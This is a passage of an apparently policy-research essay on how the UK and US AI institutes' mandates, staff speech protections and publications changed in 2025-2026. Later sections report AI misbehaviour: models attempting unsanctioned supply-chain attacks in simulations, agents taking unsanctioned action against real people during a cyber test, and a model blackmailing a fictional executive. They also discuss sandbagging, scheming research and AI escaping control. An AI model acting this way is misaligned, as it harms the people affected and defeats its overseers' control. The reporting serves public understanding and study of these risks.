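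Members of Congress warned in the Office of Representative Tonko's *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science* that these powers invite "ideological enforcement". Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Barbati-Dajches (2026) argued in *A Not So Happy Anniversary* that the order and the steps that followed had weakened protections across the government. The order contains some restraints. Its definition of misconduct excludes honest error and differences of opinion, and an employee faces discipline only for conduct that also breaks agency policy. But a scientist who accuses a political appointee of interference may now have to rely on another political appointee to investigate.

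Another clause could affect how officials assess AI risk. Under it, agencies making decisions should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions and scenarios only where these are legally required or otherwise pertinent. An appointee could cite this clause against a policy based on the possibility that AI escapes human control. A researcher could reply that the scenario isn't highly unlikely, or that the severity of its consequences makes it pertinent. The clause doesn't forbid anyone to study or discuss the scenario. Agency heads alone decide whether the order applies to national security work, a category that could cover much of what the US institute does.

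The Department of Commerce began carrying out the order in 2025. According to its *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025), NIST was adding the nine qualities to its directives and training, and had recently streamlined how it reviews papers before publication. NIST planned to survey staff about the new review process after a year.

The Department of Commerce revised its integrity order on 19 August 2026. *Scientific Integrity* (2026) leaves DAO 219-1 and whistleblower rights intact, but its provisions don't include a ban on political interference like NIST's. It does prohibit falsification, including by political appointees, and defines this to include omitting results so that the research record becomes inaccurate. An appointee who made a researcher delete failed safeguard tests from a paper could therefore be committing misconduct, but one who stopped the whole paper might not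 be, because an unpublished paper doesn't misrepresent anything.

Bureaus that have their own complaint procedures, such as NIST, may keep using them if they don't conflict with the new order. Elsewhere in the department, a five-person committee investigates serious allegations, and three of its members must be experts in the subject. The official who makes the final decision reports to the deputy secretary. Complaints about people who report directly to the secretary or deputy secretary go to the inspector general, the department's internal watchdog.

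### Career posts without the usual job protection

The right to speak protects employees less if they can't contest a dismissal. Most career officials are entitled to notice before an agency removes them and can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes much as a court does. In October 2020, Trump created a category called Schedule F, his first attempt to take these rights from officials with influence over policy. Biden revoked it, and Trump brought it back as Schedule Policy/Career on his first day in office in 2025.

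The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, published the final rule in February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March. These posts remain career jobs that agencies must fill on a nonpartisan basis. OPM (2026) justified the change by citing supervisors who find it very hard to remove people for poor performance or misconduct. It also wanted to let agencies quickly remove officials for "intentionally subverting Presidential directives".

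That phrase could cover a manager who refuses to carry out a lawful order. A hostile superior might try to apply it to a researcher who keeps circulating unwelcome results. The rule forbids political discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers, but the Office of Special Counsel no longer enforces those bans for people in the new category. OPM (2026) explains that the agencies employing them will do so instead. An official who accuses their agency of retaliation must therefore rely on that agency to enforce the ban.

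Under the rule, posts move into Schedule Policy/Career only when the president orders it. Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14410, on 3 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*). It covered about 8,000 high-ranking civil servants, who can now lose their jobs for any reason, Hsu (2026) reported for NPR in *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*. Agencies had a week to reclassify them, according to Wagner (2026) in *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*. An appendix lists the posts by agency, OPM director Kupor (2026) explained in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*.

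In July, more than 50 Democratic lawmakers asked for more information about Schedule F. Wagner (2026) found in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* that the scope of the change was hard to establish because there was little public documentation. Further transfers are possible, since the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, estimates that the rule could reach about 50,000 employees, or 2% of the federal workforce.

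A junior evaluator who runs tests at the US institute is unlikely to be among the 8,000, though senior staff who brief the White House are more likely to be. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that the government interprets "policy-influencing" to include people who view or circulate policy proposals before they are public. Because the institute now works closely with the White House, many of its staff may fit that description.

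Unions are challenging the scheme in court. The NTEU, which won the 1995 speech case, sued on the day Trump revived the order. A federal court in Washington paused the case while OPM wrote its rule, then agreed in March 2026 that the union could file a new complaint once the president had moved posts into the new category. PEER and several unions brought another case in Maryland. The Congressional Research Service's March account reports no ruling on whether the category is lawful. One question for the courts is whether "policy-making", a phrase Congress never defined, covers this many career jobs.

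Reclassified officials keep their First Amendment rights, since the protection under *Pickering* doesn't depend on job security. But courts have long let governments dismiss some policymakers for their political loyalties, and government lawyers could argue that the new category puts its members in that group. A dismissed official would have to contest that argument after losing their salary.

Newer employees have also become easier to remove. Under an April 2025 order, probationary employees lose their jobs when the trial period ends unless their agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. This can affect a large share of the staff at an office founded in late 2023.

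### Hiring questions about the president's priorities

In May 2025, OPM's Merit Hiring Plan introduced four short essay questions for applicants to most professional federal jobs. One asked applicants to explain how they would help carry out the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and to name one or two that mattered to them. OPM later told agencies not to disqualify people who left the essays blank. Several unions sued in November 2025, arguing that the question was a political loyalty test.

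The question can affect applicants without excluding anyone. An applicant who believes that the government underestimates AI risk might answer honestly and worry about the result, pick an uncontroversial executive order on cyber-security, or apply to an AI company instead. The last choice would change the range of opinion inside the institute without limiting what existing employees could say. It would also be hard to detect, because agencies keep no record of people who never applied.

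### An evaluation that contradicts an official claim

Suppose the commerce secretary announces that a new American model's safeguards reliably stop it from helping with cyber-attacks. A researcher at the US institute has just found that simple tricks get past the safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts. The researcher considers publishing the result through NIST, describing it at a conference, writing an opinion article at home and telling Congress.

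When a researcher seeks to publish through NIST, the paper may count as fundamental research if anyone can download the model it studies. NIST must then judge the paper without considering whether it would embarrass the secretary, and the researcher can appeal a refusal. The researcher would be wise to leave the secretary out of the paper, because a paragraph about the announcement could make it a policy document. If the company supplied the model in confidence, the paper has much weaker protection.

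The institute stopped making evaluations public in 2026, so this paper may not be published even if the case for it is strong. The integrity policy forbids NIST to suppress a finding for political reasons, but doesn't clearly oblige it to run a publication programme. A general halt that began before the test would be easier to defend than one announced the day after it. The researcher could cite an older NIST text that sets out a policy of publishing technical results "openly, widely, and promptly", but probably couldn't enforce it.

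At a conference, the researcher would be speaking in an official capacity, so NIST must approve the slides first. If NIST treats the talk as fundamental research, the researcher may tell a reporter that the safeguards failed in 30 attempts out of 100. If the reporter asks whether the secretary misled the public, the researcher should refer the question to a spokesperson, because only designated people may speak for the department on policy. A manager who punished the researcher for the talk might break the integrity policy, but under *Garcetti* the First Amendment would probably not protect the researcher.

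In an opinion article written at home, the researcher can criticise the secretary directly. The article must rely on public evidence, because the 30% result is unpublished and disclosing a company's trade secrets can be a crime. The researcher would write on a personal computer, send the draft to NIST for a review that can take up to 14 days, and add a disclaimer.

If NIST then dismissed the researcher over the article, a judge would probably treat the article as a citizen's speech on a public matter and apply the *Pickering* balancing test. The government might argue that companies won't share models with an office whose staff attack official policy in the newspapers. The researcher could answer that the public has a strong interest in hearing from people who understand safeguards. Either side could win, and the researcher would be out of work while the case was pending.

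The Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912 protects federal employees' right to give information to Congress, its committees or its individual members. DAO 219-1 doesn't apply to these disclosures and reprints the Act in an attachment. The researcher would need advance clearance to testify for the department, but not to write privately to a senator. Telling Congress is the clearest legal route for disclosing the unpublished result, though secrecy laws still apply to classified material.

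The Lloyd–La Follette Act sets no penalty for retaliation, so the researcher would also want protection as a whistleblower. To qualify, the researcher must reasonably believe that the information shows something like a breach of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Evidence that officials hid the test while hospitals relied on the safeguards might qualify, but an overconfident speech by the secretary wouldn't by itself. A 2012 law extends the protection to disclosures about the censorship of research, if the censorship causes one of the listed harms. It also covers many warnings that employees give as part of their jobs, which *Garcetti* left without First Amendment protection.

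If the institute retaliated, the researcher could ordinarily complain to the Office of Special Counsel. The office is now less independent of the president, because Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025 and Dellinger dropped his legal challenge a month later. A researcher whose post had moved to Schedule Policy/Career would have to complain to the agency itself.

### The main difference from Britain

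American law protects what officials say in a personal capacity much better than the British rules do. A NIST researcher can publicly oppose the president's AI policy this way, whereas a UK AISI researcher would need permission and would probably not get it. An American official can also write to a member of Congress without going through a minister. But since 2025, senior career officials and people on probation have become easier to dismiss, and some of them can no longer take complaints to the outside bodies that used to hear them. Britain has made no comparable change, although many of UK AISI's specialists are on short contracts with limited job security. A cautious American official may therefore say no more in public than a British one.

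## What ministers and the White House ordered

In 2025 both governments rewrote their institutes' mandates. The speech rules in both countries apply to individual officials, but a new mandate changes the work of everyone at an institute without forbidding anyone to say anything. The British orders concerned which risks UK AISI should study. The American orders also concerned vocabulary, and by autumn 2026 they covered the name of the technology itself.

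### UK AISI's mandate before and after February 2025

When Rishi Sunak founded UK AISI in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes this description and adds that by early 2025 the institute also studied whether AI might become autonomous and how well safety measures worked. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) gives examples of its social research, such as whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases when transport and emergency services use it. The institute had invited grant applications from researchers on these subjects.

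Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced a narrower remit for the UK institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. It would concentrate on crime and national security and "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the most important risks. He had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. It would also work closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such an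 organisation, but offered no evidence for this.

Kyle's written statement to Parliament on the same day repeats much of the letter but words the point about bias differently. The letter says the institute "will not focus" on bias, which presents the change as a decision. In the statement, Kyle used the present tense, as if nothing had changed, and wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on" such things.

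Kyle did not mention misinformation in either document, although Sunak had named it. He ruled out work on freedom of speech, which Sunak's description had not included. The two subjects are connected because research on misinformation can lead to calls for companies to remove posts, and opponents regard such removal as censorship. Kyle may have meant the exclusion of freedom of speech to cover misinformation too, but he didn't say so.

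Both documents end with the danger of losing control of AI. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility of risks coming "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that "we cannot afford to ignore them". At the time of the announcement, Meyer wrote that UK AISI no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". But Kyle's letter shows that loss of control stayed within the institute's mandate.

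### Did the work change?

According to The Independent, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but he also referred to "the changes I'm announcing today" and a "renewed focus", and his letter describes a new team and a new instruction. His claim may have been true for much of the staff, since someone who tested models for hacking skills in January 2025 could have done the same in March. But it was wrong about the mandate, and it would have been wrong for anyone planning to study biased decisions in the emergency services.

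The promise that UK AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" fits the later texts better. Kyle repeated it to Onwurah and named the programmes that would deal with bias instead. But the word "focus" leaves open whether researchers could still examine bias as a small part of a larger test. The institute's 2026 job listings include a team for "human influence", so some research on how AI affects people seems to have continued or resumed.

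Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its "focus from the start has been on security". This fairly describes its main interest, since weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control were all among the founding concerns, but it leaves out part of the mandate. Sunak had explicitly included social harms, and the institute had offered money for research on them. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the department's announcement, because ministers would have had little reason to rule out work on bias if UK AISI had never done any.

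Ministers may have been addressing different audiences. Companies that shared their models, and the specialists who tested them, would want to hear that testing would continue as before, while others, especially in Washington, might welcome a visible break with the language of "safety". Meyer thought the new mission appeared to be part of a British strategy of aligning with President Trump. In the same week, Britain and the United States both refused to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come "to talk about AI safety".

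The timing is consistent with Meyer's explanation but doesn't prove it. The government said it had rejected the Paris declaration because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and left harder questions about security unanswered. Kyle also had a domestic motive. He wanted to "unleash AI and grow the economy" and announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. He also warned Parliament about dangers from the models themselves, which he would have had no obvious reason to do if his only aim was to imitate Washington.

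### The critics and the government's reply

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from UK AISI's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that if the government stopped asking what data companies used to train their models, the largest internet platforms would decide the matter themselves.

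Meyer had asked the government who would monitor bias in future and had no answer when the article appeared. Kyle said in the letter to Onwurah that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on "AI assurance", meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

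This answers part of Birtwistle's complaint by showing that the department hadn't abandoned the subject. But helping a company develop a fairer hiring tool is different from testing the leading models for bias before their release. UK AISI had access to those models and staff who knew how to test them, and Kyle didn't say that either programme would have that access or expertise.

There is still a case for the division of labour. A university can study bias in a public model with ordinary equipment, but testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may require secret information and contact with the intelligence agencies. A small institute could reasonably concentrate on work that few others can do. Kyle came close to this argument when he wrote that the institute would build up evidence on "the most serious risks", though that phrase depends on a prior judgement about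 which risks are most serious.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed signs that UK AISI might investigate the use of AI in defence. A model's weaknesses there could let an enemy extract sensitive data. But she worried that "under the banner of security" the institute might examine such systems superficially and approve them before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation that companies couldn't influence through partnerships.

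Kyle's reply about bias doesn't address this objection, and his written statement described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading AI companies. If Khlaaf is right, the institute could study exactly the risks Kyle listed and still reach conclusions that are too lenient. Narrowing the mandate made the quality of its security testing matter more, because there was less other work to judge the institute by.

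### Washington changes the vocabulary

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had set out protections in many areas, including civil liberties, and listed a model's ability to escape human control through deception among the dangers of very powerful systems. The revocation removed the presidential policy that US AISI had served but left the institute open.

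Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It instructed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

The effect on scientists' language became visible in March, when Will Knight reported in *WIRED* that NIST had sent a new research agreement to the members of US AISI's consortium. The agreement sets out what these outside partners will contribute. The new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of them, and it asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

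The older agreement encouraged members to help find models that discriminated by race, sex, age or wealth. The revised agreement left this out, along with work on labelling AI-made content and tracing its origin. It also included a request that one group develop testing tools to expand America's global position in AI.

These instructions went to outside partners in a document about joint research, so they are weak evidence of what NIST told its own employees. They also did not stop a university from studying racial bias with its own money and publishing the results. But they showed partners which terms the government preferred. Scientists who hoped to stay in the consortium could describe the same robustness test as "security" work, but this was harder for those who studied discrimination, because the new priority used "bias" to mean the political slant of a model's answers.

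### Lutnick's six tasks and the AI Action Plan

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, replaced US AISI with CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement on the change, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

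This was an odd charge against US AISI, whose testing was voluntary, and Lutnick kept it that way. His new centre had six tasks:

- develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary testing agreements and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security;
- compare American and rival AI systems, and follow the adoption of foreign ones;
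- look for security flaws, hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- develop and run evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help secure American dominance of international standards.

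Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, while Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). News reports often describe both changes as a move from "safety" to "security", which is accurate only for the British name. The mandate Lutnick gave CAISI can fairly be called security-focused, since three of its six tasks deal directly with security and none contains the word "innovation".

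The centre's national security evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". For an official worried about AI escaping human control, "demonstrable" could be the most important word in the document. Researchers can demonstrate parts of that danger, such as a model's deception of its testers, but not the catastrophe itself before it happens. A manager could use the wording to approve or reject a deception study. Lutnick named no task concerned with loss of control, whereas Kyle had at least told Parliament not to ignore it.

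Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, welcomed the new mandate. Its president, Brad Carson, thought the mandate's attention to vulnerabilities and model evaluation showed an understanding that "innovation and security must go hand in hand", and asked Congress to give CAISI enough money and authority. The group also traced NIST's work on advanced AI to Trump's first term, which, like Hogarth's claim about Britain, made the change look smaller. This may also have been good tactics, since a Republican administration is less likely to close an office it considers its own.

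The White House gave NIST more precise instructions in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to identify and reduce the harms their systems might cause. This instruction was broader than Lutnick's changes to the work of one small office, because it would change how the government described AI risk to the whole economy.

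The plan also assigned CAISI to test the leading American models for national security risks with their developers, help other agencies carry out their own evaluations, and study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. The last task is a test for political bias, so the administration still supported measuring bias, but it had changed which kinds counted and whose models were under suspicion.

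The plan also partly restored a subject Lutnick had left out. It acknowledged that developers don't fully understand how their most advanced systems work, and proposed a research programme on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), control and robustness. The Defense Department's research agency would lead the programme, with CAISI's help. An American official who wanted to study how AI might evade its operators could cite this passage for support, if they described the work in terms of control and reliability.

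### Tasks dropped, kept and added

The table compares the 2023 and 2024 mandates with the 2025 texts. "Not mentioned" means that the 2025 texts neither assign the task nor forbid it.

| Task | UK AISI | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped as a focus; Kyle pointed to other DSIT programmes | Dropped from the consortium's agreement; work on "ideological bias" added |
| Misinformation | Not mentioned | Dropped: the Action Plan told NIST to remove it from the risk framework |
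| Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons | Kept, as the main focus | Kept, as the main examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Voluntary testing with companies | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Kept, with less prominence | Missing from Lutnick's tasks; research on AI control added by the Action Plan |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Expanded, with a new team | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Added: an instruction to test models from any country | Added: checks for backdoors, foreign influence and censorship |
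| Opposing foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Added |

In their stated priorities, the two governments agreed most about weapons and cyber-attacks, and both moved away from discrimination as a concern. They differed over loss of control, which Kyle described as a possible danger and Lutnick did not mention. The American institute also acquired the job of representing American companies against foreign regulators, which no neutral testing laboratory would have. An evaluator there might find a dangerous flaw in an American model while colleagues were arguing abroad that such models needed no further rules. The mandate doesn't require anyone to hide the flaw, but it creates a conflict of interest, because the finding could weaken the institute's case abroad.

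These texts all assign work. None requires officials to believe that bias is harmless or forbids them to say in private that it isn't. The documents can't show whether the institutes' publications changed afterwards.

### The consortium loses "safety"

In 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium whose members had received the new agreement in March 2025, renaming it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Under Biden, its purpose had been to support "safe and trustworthy AI". According to The National, NIST said that the new name reflected "newly expanded goals" and that reorienting the group would help carry out the AI Action Plan.

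NIST said the consortium would now concentrate on innovation and adoption, with six task groups working on different aspects of "AI measurement science and evaluation". It would also continue some of its earlier work, and NIST invited new organisations to apply. Members would still measure what AI systems do, but the stated purpose was now to help people build and use them. A test of how often a medical model makes mistakes can serve either the old purpose or the new one, but a study that might conclude that hospitals shouldn't use the model at all suits the old purpose better.

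### "Super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence"

The White House still used the term "artificial intelligence" in June 2026, when it published the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order that followed.

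That order, Executive Order 14434, is the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 29 September. Giella (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Every executive department and agency must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that isn't a statute.

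The order defines "super intelligence" (SI) as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing federal law. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. In a federal report, "super intelligence" therefore includes a program that recommends films as well as a model that outperforms every human scientist.

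*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing rules, contracts and grants may keep the old words, and that the rest of the order applies only as far as the law allows. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

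NIST belongs to the executive branch, so the order binds it and the US institute within it, but not Congress, the courts, the states, private companies or UK AISI. The next day, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his own order keeping "artificial intelligence" in state documents. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that from 2027 Congress would use the new term only for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

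Trump went further on social media, calling anyone who still used the old term "the enemy". The executive order covers only official documents, and the post is not an order, so a NIST researcher who writes a newspaper article at home may still call the technology AI. But a researcher who could easily lose their job might decide that using the old term wasn't worth the risk.

NIST complied quickly, and by the afternoon of 30 September it had retitled its general web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), although links on the page still led to an "AI Risk Management Framework". It also renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that puts innovation ahead of standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the same role as before, and opens with Lutnick's 2025 wording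 almost unchanged, except that "commercial AI systems" have become "commercial SI systems".

Other agencies had more trouble. Dinner (2026) obtained internal documents and meeting recordings from NASA for *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The material shows senior officials pressing staff to speed up the changes and employees raising concerns. A NASA page that Friesen (2024) wrote before the order is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* and states that the agency is still updating its communications. Giella found both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" on one State Department page, and half of the 12 Energy Department projects in an announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names.

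The official explanation is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". Lawler (2026) gives a more practical reason in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*: politicians and technology executives feared that public hostility to AI and data centres would slow the industry. Company representatives told Lawler that they would use "SI" with the president and the federal government, though some doubted it would spread further. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

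Unlike renaming a gulf, the change causes a problem for people who assess AI risk. Researchers already used "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the best human minds at almost everything, and many of them consider it far more dangerous than earlier systems. Federal officials now have to use nearly the same word for both kinds of AI. In an official report, the warning "superintelligence could escape human control" could now refer to any AI, and a reader might reasonably find it absurd.

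For example, NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the institute's draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "Uplift" means how much better someone performs a task, such as planning a cyber-attack, with a model's help than without it. Calling the model "SI" doesn't change the measurement, but a reader who knows the term's older meaning might think that the guide applies only to superhuman systems, or that NIST believes such systems already exist.

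The order probably doesn't breach NIST's integrity policy, because replacing one noun with another changes neither a scientist's data nor their opinions, as long as everyone remembers the order's definition. Officials can also avoid the ambiguity by writing "systems that outperform the best human experts". The order therefore makes one view of risk harder to express but doesn't prohibit it.

The new name also does not commit the government to optimism. On 4 December 2026 Trump said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

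### Burnham's statement on human control

The most important recent change in Britain is in what the prime minister says about AI. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office published a statement by Andy Burnham called *We need to draw a line in the sand – humans must remain in control of AI*. Burnham asked all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

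Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain would pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the warning placed no immediate new duties on companies.

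Kyle had already told Parliament in February 2025 that risks might come from the models themselves. Burnham moved this idea from the end of a ministerial letter to the title of a prime minister's statement. He was mainly concerned with AI that nobody directs, while Kyle's main examples had been criminals and hostile states using AI as a tool.

A change in ministers' views changes which opinions are awkward for British officials. In early 2025, a UK AISI researcher who thought loss of control was the greatest danger worked under a minister who talked mostly about weapons, hackers and fraud. By December 2026, the prime minister shared that researcher's view. The impartiality rules hadn't changed, but a colleague who thought the danger was remote now held the view that could embarrass the government.

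## What the institutes published before and after

If the new mandates changed what the institutes tell the public about AI risk, their publications should differ before and after. Five features are easy to compare: the risks a document names, the words it uses for them, how firmly it states its conclusions, whose models the institute tested, and whether it recommends a policy. After its renaming, UK AISI wrote less about "safety" in general and far more about AI that escapes human control. The US institute switched from publishing tests of American models to tests of Chinese ones. In October 2026 it also took up the control problem, using the new official vocabulary.

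### UK AISI's blog before and after February 2025

UK AISI keeps an index of its blog with a short summary of each post. By late October 2026 the index had 97 entries, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after. Counting words and subjects in their titles and summaries is a crude method, but anyone can repeat it.

| Title or summary | Before (25 posts) | After (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the word "safety", except in the names of institutes and of the international AI safety report | 9 | 5 |
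| Uses "security" or "cybersecurity", except in names | 0 | 7 |
| Uses "bias" or "discrimination" | 0 | 0 |
| Concerns AI that deceives, disobeys or escapes its operators, or ways to prevent this | 1 | 18 |
| Mentions fraud, child sexual abuse or other crime apart from hacking | 0 | 4 |
| Names a Chinese model | 0 | 2 |

The share of entries using "safety" fell from 36% to 7%. A change of topic explains part of the fall. Three of the nine earlier posts concerned "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe, and the institute later wrote less about these. "Security" did not replace "safety". Most later entries use neither word and name their specific subject, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

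The row for bias is surprising, given how much people argued about dropping the subject. Summaries leave things out, and the full text of UK AISI's February 2024 post on its approach to evaluations included an example of biased model output. But bias was never prominent in what the institute published, which supports Ian Hogarth's claim about its main focus more than his critics acknowledged.

Other research on society continued. In September 2025, seven months after Peter Kyle narrowed the remit, UK AISI published a study called "Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?". That December, the journal *Science* published the institute's persuasion experiments, which had more than 76,000 participants. The institute's research agenda of May 2025 listed human influence and societal resilience alongside cyber-attacks, weapons, crime and autonomous systems. The posts on crime closely fit Kyle's order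 for a criminal misuse team, but the exclusion of bias is much harder to see in the published work.

Several things besides ministers could explain the rise from one post on control to 18. Few models in 2024 could do much without a person guiding each step, so there was less uncontrolled behaviour to study. UK AISI also built control and alignment teams, which published on those subjects. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced grants to 60 outside research projects and total funding of £27 million from the institute and its partners.

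Eight of the 18 posts came out in 2025, well before Andy Burnham became prime minister, so the institute can't have been following his lead on human control, and he was more likely following the institute's.

### How firmly UK AISI describes a danger

UK AISI's third and fourth progress reports, from February and May 2024, were largely about building an organisation. They covered the hiring of 23 researchers, the growth of the technical team to more than 30, and a new office in San Francisco. The institute published its first technical results in May 2024 as a "snapshot". It tested five models without naming them, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute renamed to AI Security Institute*.

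By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems, and it collected the results in its first Frontier AI Trends Report. The introduction still describes UK AISI as "dedicated to AI safety and security research", so the word "safety" was not forbidden. Ministers presented the findings more cautiously than the researchers might have needed to. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the results as neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk, which is a fair description of laboratory tests. It also mentions cleaner energy and better public services, which is the government's own message about growth.

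The institute's findings then became more alarming because its measurements had changed, and ministers did not need to ask for a gloomier tone. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon exceeded the faster trend too.

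UK AISI also began to attach bad news to named products. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. UK AISI acknowledged in July that its simulated networks lack the active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts that a well-protected network would have. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. (A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people rely on.)

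The institute was just as frank about itself. In summer 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A later post examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unapproved supply-chain attack. An institute that softened its findings to protect ministers or suppliers would have had good reason to keep this quiet, though the real institute may also have expected the story to leak.

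None of the 97 entries calls for a law. The closest to a policy recommendation is a 12 October 2026 post on the technical practices that AI companies most urgently need, and it recommends steps for companies rather than Parliament. UK AISI's researchers became blunter about what models do, but they still left it to ministers to say what the state should do about it.

### Criticism of scheming research from inside the institute

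UK AISI's researchers don't all agree about the control problem. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the institute, published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which criticises research into whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers never intended. Several others at the institute were working on closely related questions.

"Lessons from a Chimp", a paper from the UK institute, compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan, and some observers thought she had invented a name for it. She might equally have been pointing out some water and a bird. Later analysis of another chimpanzee, Nim, suggested that much of his signing copied or responded to his trainers.

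Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in work on scheming. They thought researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, often ran tests without proper controls, described models in terms of human wants and beliefs, and had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. A model that blackmails a fictional executive in a contrived test may be pursuing a goal, or it may be continuing the story its testers wrote. They did not conclude that scheming is impossible or unimportant, and they recommended more rigorous ways to study it.

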